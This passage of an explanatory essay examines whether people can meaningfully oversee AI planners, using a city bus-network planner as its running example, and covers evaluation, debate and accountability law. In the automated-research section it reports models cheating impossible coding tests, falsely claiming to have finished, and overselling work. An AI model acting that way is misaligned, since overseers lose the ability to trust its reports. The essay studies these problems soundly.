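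If the city can afford only one planner, it can at least require the case against each option. Herdağdelen and colleagues traced the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and found that it seldom explained why a competent expert might choose the other. Stephen Turner thinks a carefully written file of standing instructions could make an assistant explain this routinely. People may also welcome hearing the opposing case. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would ask about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they picked one that shared their values but recommended the option they had not favoured, compared with 31% for one that agreed with both their values and their decision, and 29% for one that backed their decision for different reasons.

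That experiment measured whom people wanted to ask, so it doesn't show that they decided better afterwards, but it does suggest how to write the opposing case. Councillors who care mainly about access to work will probably pay more attention to an argument for the evening bus that begins with the night nurse's job than to one about the route's heritage. If the planner benefits from a weak opposing case, it should not write both sides. A separate copy told to defeat the proposal can write the opposing case instead, since it has no such incentive to weaken it.

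Asking people to record a judgment before they see the proposal keeps the AI system from stating its position first. In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic study, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and often probably before the analyst had any view. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion we hear, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

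People need to write down their own assessment before they see the AI's proposal. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to say they didn't know, even when it appeared on the screen without their asking. Participants with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors helped only partly. "We don't know yet" is often the right answer for a committee to give to a plan, and showing the plan first may make that answer harder to give.

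Writing down a judgment doesn't make people stick to it. Six in ten of the analysts who had already stated a preference gave it up when the agent disagreed, including the one with the detailed plan. This is lower than the 86% for all decisions, but people who state a preference first may be more confident to begin with. Not everyone should stick to a first judgment, since some of the agent's arguments were presumably good. A record is useful because it shows when someone changed their mind, which the analysts' own explanations seldom did.

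Councillors can't sketch a bus network before they open the proposal, but they can write down the standard they intend to apply. Each could record how many extra minutes of average waiting she would accept to bring another one per cent of residents within reach of a stop. If most write 0.3, which favours B among the three networks described earlier, and then approve A, the chair can ask what persuaded them. They may have learned something from the plan about what faster buses are worth, or they may find that the only argument any of them can give is a sentence from the planner's report.

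## Whether people can judge plans they could not have made

Human-centred autonomy assumes that people can judge plans they could not have made. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the usual reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which is that for many tasks, work is easier to evaluate than to produce. He included alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. But a councillor whose only argument is a sentence from the planner's report may have tested that sentence, or she may have had no way to test it.

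### Checking and creating

A completed sudoku is easy to check, though filling it in may take an hour of trial and error. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A formal proof is similar, because a program can check each step against the rules of logic even if the proof took years to find. Digital signatures came up in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), when Leike discussed the same idea with an audience. It is very hard to produce a valid signature without the secret key, but anyone can verify one.

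Parts of the bus plan are easier to check than to make. With 30 routes and five possible frequencies for each, the planner has 5³⁰ combinations, or about 900 billion billion. A clerk can check whether one of them fits the budget by adding up thirty figures. But unlike a correct sudoku, an affordable bus network may be much worse than another that the council has never seen. Rejecting a plan is also easier than approving it, because one missed connection can show that a timetable fails the hospital, while approval requires some confidence that the plan has no serious faults.

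In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues add that people judge some fuzzy tasks well and others badly. They call a task hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

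| Kind of task | Example from research | Example from the bus project |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a mathematical result | Does the network stay within the bus-hours? |
| Fuzzy, but easy to supervise | Deciding whether a picture shows a bus | Is the route map easy to read? |
| Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Working out what many experiments imply about an AI system's safety | Will the estate still be a good place to live without a car? |

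Experts can be wrong about hard questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because they kept testing their ideas, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A city can test a bus network by running it, though it will learn only about the effects that someone measures.

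### Predicting what a plan will do

Judging the bus plan may take more forecasting than making it did. The planner only had to shorten the average journey, so it could design the network without predicting how residents would respond. To judge the estate's evening service, the committee has to predict what residents will do when the last bus leaves at eight. Some may buy cars, and others may change jobs or move away.

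A planner that can test its ideas has another advantage over someone who must judge them on paper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI models that plan machine-learning experiments, also tested how well models predict results. For each of 1,173 experiments, the models read a description, along with earlier experiments and their scores, and predicted the score. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on the benchmark's scale, and random variation limited the lowest achievable error to about 0.21. Models have closed about half of that gap. Yet the best model designs experiments more efficiently than human experts do, partly because it can see the result of one experiment before choosing the next. A committee that must approve a bus network before it starts running has to rely on prediction.

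The planner may even have made the right prediction without the committee learning of it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 riders travel for 30 minutes and the other five, all from the estate, travel for 90, so the average is 33 minutes. If those five stop taking the bus, the average in the ticket records falls to 30, although nobody's journey is quicker. The committee sees a three-minute improvement, while a planner that predicts these records accurately may have to represent in its internal calculations that the five riders have left.

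Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The system may have information that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, even though the picture still looks normal.

Simply training the system to answer questions doesn't solve the problem. People can mark its answers only where they know the truth, and two different habits earn full marks there:

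1. The system reports what its own model of the world represents.
2. It reports what a person would conclude from the camera or the ticket records.

These habits give different answers only when the person would be mistaken, which is when the council most needs the first habit. Training on questions that people can already answer doesn't favour that habit. This planner has the relevant information, unlike the one that had no record of the hospital clinic's move, but the evaluator can't get that information out of it.

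The evaluator also has to know what to ask. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gave the example of someone who asks an AI for a fusion power generator. The design might work as promised but also make it easy to build a bomb. A person who never thinks to ask about bombs could get honest answers to every question and still approve the design.

### What reviewers catch

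Experiments with AI agents suggest that people miss errors even when they can see the relevant facts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a flight. The agent drafted a plan and carried it out in a simulation. The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action.

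Three of the six plans were sound and three had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the instructions explained that the agent could take only one action per step, but the plan put two transactions into a single step. Unless the plan was corrected, the agent carried out only one of them.

Among participants who could not edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted each sound plan, depending on the task and group, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one. Their trust matched the plan's quality about half the time, as it would have if they had trusted every plan. Being able to edit the plans made no overall difference to this rate. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

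Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, but worsened all three plans that were already good. The alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. When the agent then ran without supervision, 75% of outcomes in the alarm task were correct with edited plans, compared with 95% without editing.

Correcting the agent's actions was more useful, at least for planning a trip to Japan. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Perhaps participants found it easier to notice that an itinerary left out something they had asked for than to predict that a list of steps would go wrong.

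The study's agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old at the time, so the study provides little evidence about how good current plans are. The participants were also paid and had no connection to the tasks, which somebody else had written. The study's evidence about reviewers is better supported, because later work with stronger models found a similar problem.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used an agent that browsed the web and recorded its actions. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants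 noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a short text cited evidence for its answer, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants recognised | Right answers that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
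| Text with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when it contains a wrong price.

In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and tested this new display against the standard one, using an agent based on GPT-5. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard display. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. But participants' average confidence in answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even where the record was wrong.

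In the off-switch game, a more reliable machine needed a more accurate judge, and the flowchart results show how demanding that requirement can be. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 answers right and a reviewer performs as people did with the flowchart. She would stop about four of the ten wrong answers and reject seven or eight right ones, so her work is worthwhile only if stopping a wrong answer is worth at least about twice as much as keeping a right one. If the agent gets 99 right, she would reject about eight right answers and have a 39% chance of stopping the one wrong answer, so stopping it would have to be worth about 21 times as much as keeping a right one. If she performed as people did with the specification, she would reject no right answers, but that rate comes from a dozen people judging one right answer each, which is too few to establish it.

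A larger body of older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do better when the people were the stronger partner, and worse when the AI was. Those experiments predate today's agents, and most organisations want more from a reviewer than average accuracy. But the results give a city little reason to assume that adding a committee to a good planner will improve its forecasts.

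### Experts and AI researchers

A reviewer who knows the field might do better than paid strangers or office workers. Research is a useful test because experts there judge plans for a living. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided the work that AI might take over into running machine-learning experiments and deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure the second without the first.

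Their benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research. An AI model or a human expert proposes experiments and interprets the results, and a separate AI coder does all the programming. Everyone has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the standard. They then compared how much computing each researcher needed to reach the same score:

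compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

People were still better at judging results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. People and machines didn't differ in originality, though. A classifier found no wholly new component in any submission from either group.

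The problems suited the models in one respect, because each came with a fast and reliable score. *Benchmarking real work* argues that tasks with such scores are easier to include in a benchmark and easier to train on, so benchmarks tend to overestimate ability. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested this effect by withholding the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so they might also have done worse without it.

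TasteVal also doesn't measure the choice of which problem to study. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer. It gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short, though they were better at finding the directions a community would work on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it used. But the comparison treats the community's choices as the standard, so an agent would get no credit for a good idea the community had overlooked.

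An expert's advantage therefore seems smallest where a score is enough to decide between options. A transport engineer may soon be a poor judge of which simulation the bus planner should run next, but still have good reasons to object that the simulation measures the wrong thing.

### Critics, debate and decomposition

If people can't check a plan unaided, other AI systems might help them. The simplest is a critic that looks for flaws and reports them. TasteVal used one to read the complete record of every attempt and find submissions that had raised their scores by forbidden means. People confirmed each accusation before discarding a submission. This saves a lot of reading, but a person who examines only the accusations can correct false alarms but not catch flaws the critic missed. If the critic overlooks the estate's evening buses, for example, nothing in its report will prompt the committee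 to check them.

Debate is meant to discourage AI systems from omitting things. Two systems argue for opposite conclusions, so each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole plan if the dispute comes down to one point she can check. Suppose one system says a nurse can get home after the late shift and the other denies it. The first cites a connection at 22:10, and the second replies that the connecting bus leaves at 22:08. A councillor can settle this by checking the timetable.

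Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 with questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. AI debaters who could see it argued for different answers and quoted passages from it. Human judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% without help. Quotations can settle a dispute about a text, but two systems that disagree about whether the estate will be a good place to live may never get to a fact that a councillor can look up.

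Decomposition divides one hard judgment into smaller ones, which people check separately and then combine. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the smaller questions to still be fuzzy, though the method helps as long as those questions are easier than the original. They also say that combining the answers is harder when the answers depend on each other.

Suppose a bus network is equally likely to be good or bad, and the council receives ten favourable reports about it. Each report was four times as likely to be favourable if the network is good as if it is bad. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds that the network is good by four, so the ten together raise them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If all ten rest on the same forecast of demand, they amount to one report, so the odds are only four to one and the network has a one in five chance of being bad. A council that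 treated these reports as independent would be far too confident, even if each was correct about what it examined.

Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team spent much of 2025 on such methods and made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from extra reasoning, which makes them poor tests of the methods. The team made more progress where it could measure something, as in automated auditing, where one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a good deal by this measure during 2025, though Leike calls it very imperfect.

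### Does supervision grow with planning?

An AI supervisor that helps people judge plans might keep up with an AI planner because both improve together. In December 2022, Christiano debated this idea with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In Christiano's simplified scheme, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of one model and receive the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that people, with AI help, judge to have good consequences, and the supervisor for answers that people, also with AI help, judge to be accurate.

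Alfour objected that planners will eventually have to propose complex and dangerous plans. He saw no reason to expect a supervisor's judgment to extend to these plans, because developers can't train it on realistic examples of them. Christiano asked why the planner's ability would extend to such plans if the supervisor's did not. Alfour suggested that a planner learns by acting on its surroundings, such as by using a calculator. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the calculator's output too, and could give the planner a low rating for using it if that looked risky.

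Christiano's question is a good one, because a planner that shares a model with the supervisor has no separate knowledge of its own. But he also said that his own research concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands a consequence and the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers, which is the problem of latent knowledge again. The planner can learn from results what works, even where people would have predicted wrongly. The supervisor learns from people's opinions about which answers are accurate, so its knowledge can grow as fast as the planner's without its answers revealing any more of what it knows.

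Alfour still worried that a safe planner might become part of a larger system that included tools and notes outside the model, and that nobody could foresee how that system would behave. Christiano answered that a good evaluation should already count this among the consequences of the planner's actions. His answer does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to predict that consequence.

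Even if Christiano is right, it is the AI supervisor that keeps up with the planner. The committee has the same members as before.

### Carlsmith and Bowkis on automated research

Alignment research raises the same issue with higher stakes, because AI agents may soon produce much of the evidence on whether their successors are safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by what people can use to judge it, and he is fairly hopeful about evaluating some alignment work. Research is easiest to judge when the aim is to raise a number. Normal science is harder, but he thinks people have a good record of evaluating it, and much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people have to judge largely by thinking about it, as they do with philosophy or futurism.

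Carlsmith concludes that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research despite the many ways it could fail. Making very advanced AI safe may take an enormous amount of work in a short time. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on scarce human researchers, safety will fall behind.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others, which resembles a mild form of grader optimisation. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model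 being tested could learn from the name that it is in a test. Agents can also produce far more work than people can read, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Some evidence supports the concern about mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from April 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that oversell their work and leave out problems, mostly on tasks that are harder or that a program can't easily check. If that pattern persists, AI planners will be least candid about the plans that people find hardest to judge.

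Carlsmith's optimism depends on whether people's record of judging human science carries over to AI science. That record owes a lot to independent groups that made different mistakes and corrected each other over decades. AI agents that share a model and training process are less independent. Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment researchers can't always wait for correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

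Leike argues in his essay that people need to evaluate only an automated researcher, not a superintelligence, and that this researcher can be about as good as they are, so they can still read its work. If the researcher's judgment is poor, they can let it try many ideas, then select the interesting results and have agents replicate them. Replication exposes lucky results, but not a mistaken assumption that all the agents share.

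Experiments so far have mostly not tested the disputed kinds of research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents that closed most of a performance gap were working to raise a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and compares the automated researchers with 28 people experienced in AI safety. It warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. These successes support Carlsmith's view of the first kind of research but don't settle the question for the others.

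Bowkis and colleagues describe how undetected errors could arise but don't estimate how common or serious they would be, and they don't propose abandoning automation. Their most practical suggestion is to test methods of supervision on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, so that researchers can check whether the non-experts were right. Their argument applies less to a bus network, which the city can run for a few months and then change, than to the sale of a depot, where the council may not learn that the forecast was wrong until somebody has built flats on the site.

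### When help becomes replacement

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the human role might shrink without anyone announcing that agents have taken over the judging. At first, agents run experiments, while people set the targets, interpret the results and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Later, agents also choose the measures and assemble the evidence into an overall assessment, and people act more like a funding body reading the final report on a grant.

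A city could look for this change by planting known flaws in trial plans. Suppose the committee alone finds 40 of 100 flaws, an AI critic alone finds 80, and the committee with the critic finds 81. The critic has helped the committee, but the councillors add only one flaw to the number the critic finds alone. Asking the councillors whether they feel in charge would be a poor substitute for this test, as the data analysts who repeated their agent's arguments showed.

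People often accept plans they can't check line by line, such as a surgeon's, because they know something about the surgeon's training and how earlier patients fared. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. The council could check the process by comparing the planner's past forecasts with what happened in each district. A good record would justify some trust in the next forecast if the new plan resembles the old ones and the record includes riders who gave up.

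A critic can take over the forecasting and leave the choice of standard to people. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day. The three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. A better agent could have found all the prices, but it would still have had to ask which days the family meant to visit.

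## Accountability for a plan made by a machine

A transport committee can leave all the forecasting to AI systems, but it still has to sign the plan. The most familiar argument for human-centred autonomy depends on that signature:

1. When a plan harms people, somebody should have to explain it and bear the consequences.
2. An AI system can't do this, because it has no job, money or liberty to lose.
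3. A person who had the right to reject the plan can fairly do it.
4. People should therefore keep the right to reject plans.

The third step is the doubtful one, because it treats the right to approve a plan as enough to make someone responsible for it, whatever they knew and however long they had to review it. Suppose the committee's chair approves a bus network that leaves the hillside estate without evening service, and the only mention of this is on page 340 of an annex. Residents can now direct their complaints to her, but she may not be the person responsible.

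### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Its premise is that people are responsible for an action only if they have control over it, which means they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle he was using normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

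No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagined office-tower lifts that learn from traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would learn, and the building's staff gave no order that caused the delay. The mistake is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

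Human-centred autonomy offers human checks on the machine's decisions as a remedy. Matthias was sceptical of such checks. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. An expert who verified each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but a clinic that had such an expert would not need the program. He also thought supervision impossible when a machine works too fast for a person to follow or has better information than its supervisor.

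This overstates the difficulty a little, because a clinic with one pathologist and a thousand samples might well want both. Unlike the lifts, the bus planner produces a plan and waits, so speed is no obstacle. But it has better information than the committee, which is partly why the city bought it.

Another reply to Matthias is that someone chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Likewise, a council that adopts software it can't predict is responsible for taking that risk. But the risk may have been reasonable, and being responsible for taking it doesn't make the council responsible for every flaw in every plan.

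How much the gap matters also depends on the kind of accountability. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) lists five kinds: legal, professional, political, administrative and social. A night nurse who loses her bus home could go to court, complain to the engineers' professional body, vote against the council, ask the public auditor to investigate, or organise a protest. Voters may remove councillors who did nothing wrong, as they often do when the economy turns down. The third step of the argument is therefore true of political accountability, which needs only an office and an election. Blame needs more than that, because it would be unfair to discipline the chair over page 340 unless a careful chair would have found it.

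### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to specify what kind of control makes someone responsible for what a machine does. They began with a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted this theory into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

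Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the relevant facts. A well-known image classifier fails this test because it relied on snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. It seemed to work perfectly because most of the wolf pictures contained snow, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The chair can test the bus planner by changing something and seeing whether the plan changes. If she tells it that nobody should lose a job because there is no bus, the plan ought to include evening routes. If the hospital adds a night shift, the timetable ought to change too. A planner fails the test if it counts estate residents giving up on the bus as an improvement, because it is responding to the ticket records rather than to the journeys the council cares about.

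The condition does not settle whose reasons count, and they may be those of the chair, lawmakers or designers. A system can also satisfy the condition while serving a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which no one meets both requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

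The bus plan could easily have the same problem. The software company's engineers know that their forecasts are poor for evening travel, but they regard the network as the city's business. The chair accepts that she will have to answer for the network but believes the forecasts are equally good at all hours. Her signature only confirms that she accepts responsibility and adds nothing to her understanding.

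Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a chair who skipped the briefing on the forecasts can't excuse herself by saying she didn't understand them. If the company left the weakness out of the briefing, it is responsible instead. Users have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

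Engineers have found these conditions hard to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for practice, though researchers have begun to score how much control each person has over an automated car. The chair's difficulty is knowing how much she has to understand. It seems fair to expect her to know whom the plan makes worse off and where the forecasts are weakest, if someone has told her, but nobody would expect her to rebuild the demand model.

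### Who takes the blame

When nobody meets these conditions, people may still blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the person nearest to it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. The managers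 had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but kept the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to accounts that look no further. She sees the same risk with self-driving cars, such as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

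In the bus project, the clerk who confirmed four hundred timetable uploads and the transport officer who had two days to write a recommendation are more likely to become crumple zones than the chair is. Her committee chose the software and set the deadlines, so she resembles the plant's managers more than its operators. An inquiry could truthfully report that the officer missed the evening cuts without investigating who gave him only two days.

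*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that oversight rules can encourage this. Green examined 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that officials can override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

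Green's second criticism is that the promise of a human check leads people to accept flawed systems. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

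The rule can then protect the people who bought the system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work rather than facial recognition, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. As Green points out, the chief and the vendors had more say than those two officers over whether the police used such a system.

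Green's evidence on human performance comes largely from algorithms that score individuals, and it predates today's agents. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody knows whether the Wisconsin court would have banned COMPAS if judges had no discretion. But that claim doesn't depend on overseers doing their work badly, because he argues that even perfect quality control would make it harder to object to a system that nobody should use, such as one that violates people's rights.

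Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before an agency could use an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a justification, including evidence that people can actually oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

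Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment of a particular decision, as when a judge looks at a risk score. A council that debates a whole bus network in public is closer to what he recommends. His criticism applies more directly to the clerk and the transport officer, whose checks may reassure the council without finding many problems. He would also want the council to approve the use of the planner itself, not only its plans.

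### Matching responsibility to control

Defenders of human oversight can accept these criticisms and allocate responsibility more carefully. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) propose that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. For the bus plan, that means asking what each person could change, how much time they had and what they knew.

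| Person or body | Power | Time | Information | Fair responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Chooses the goal, the software and the deadlines | Months | Advice from staff and suppliers | Adopting the planner and setting the conditions for review |
| Committee chair | Can send the plan back | Two weeks | The report and answers to her questions | The trade-offs in the report, and the obvious questions she didn't ask |
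| Transport officer | Can only recommend | Two days | The report and annexes | An honest account of what he checked |
| Clerk | Can stop an upload | Seconds per file | One timetable at a time | Obvious errors in a file |
| Software company | Designs the planner and its reports | Years | Test results and known weaknesses | Defects, and weaknesses it did not disclose |

If a city wants the officer to answer for everything in the annexes, it has to give him more than two days and the right to halt the process. Otherwise it should hold him responsible for less and say so before anything goes wrong.

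Some responsibility may remain unassigned even after it is divided among those involved. A forecast and a timetable might each be reasonable but combine badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. The city could pay for evening taxis for the estate without finding anyone at fault, but that alone would not give residents an explanation for losing their buses.

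Matching responsibility to knowledge also seems to reward ignorance, because the less the chair knows, the less she has to answer for. Tracing removes some of this incentive, because it makes her responsible for a decision to stay ignorant. It helps less when committee members would gladly have read the annexes but had too much work. In that case, whoever set the workload is responsible.

### What European law requires of oversight

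Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this reply into a legal duty. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess claims for benefits. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

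- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duties therefore fall mainly on the companies and organisations, not on the individual overseer. Together the two articles cover power and information well, but an overseer could claim time only as part of the "necessary support". Green's evidence is also a problem for the second item on the list, because he reports that people still over-rely on automation after training and explicit instructions to verify.

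These duties were due to start in August 2026 but do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The amendment did not change what the oversight duties require. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly just gave more time.

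A bus planner would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes safety components used in managing road traffic and systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, but not software that proposes routes. If the city also used the planner to assign shifts according to each driver's behaviour, that function probably would count. The Act could then protect drivers from poorly supervised shift assignments without protecting passengers, such as a nurse who works nights, from poorly supervised route planning.

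### An airline and its chatbot

People harmed by an organisation need someone to compensate them, whoever inside it is at fault. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that they can be compensated even if no person approved the machine's output.

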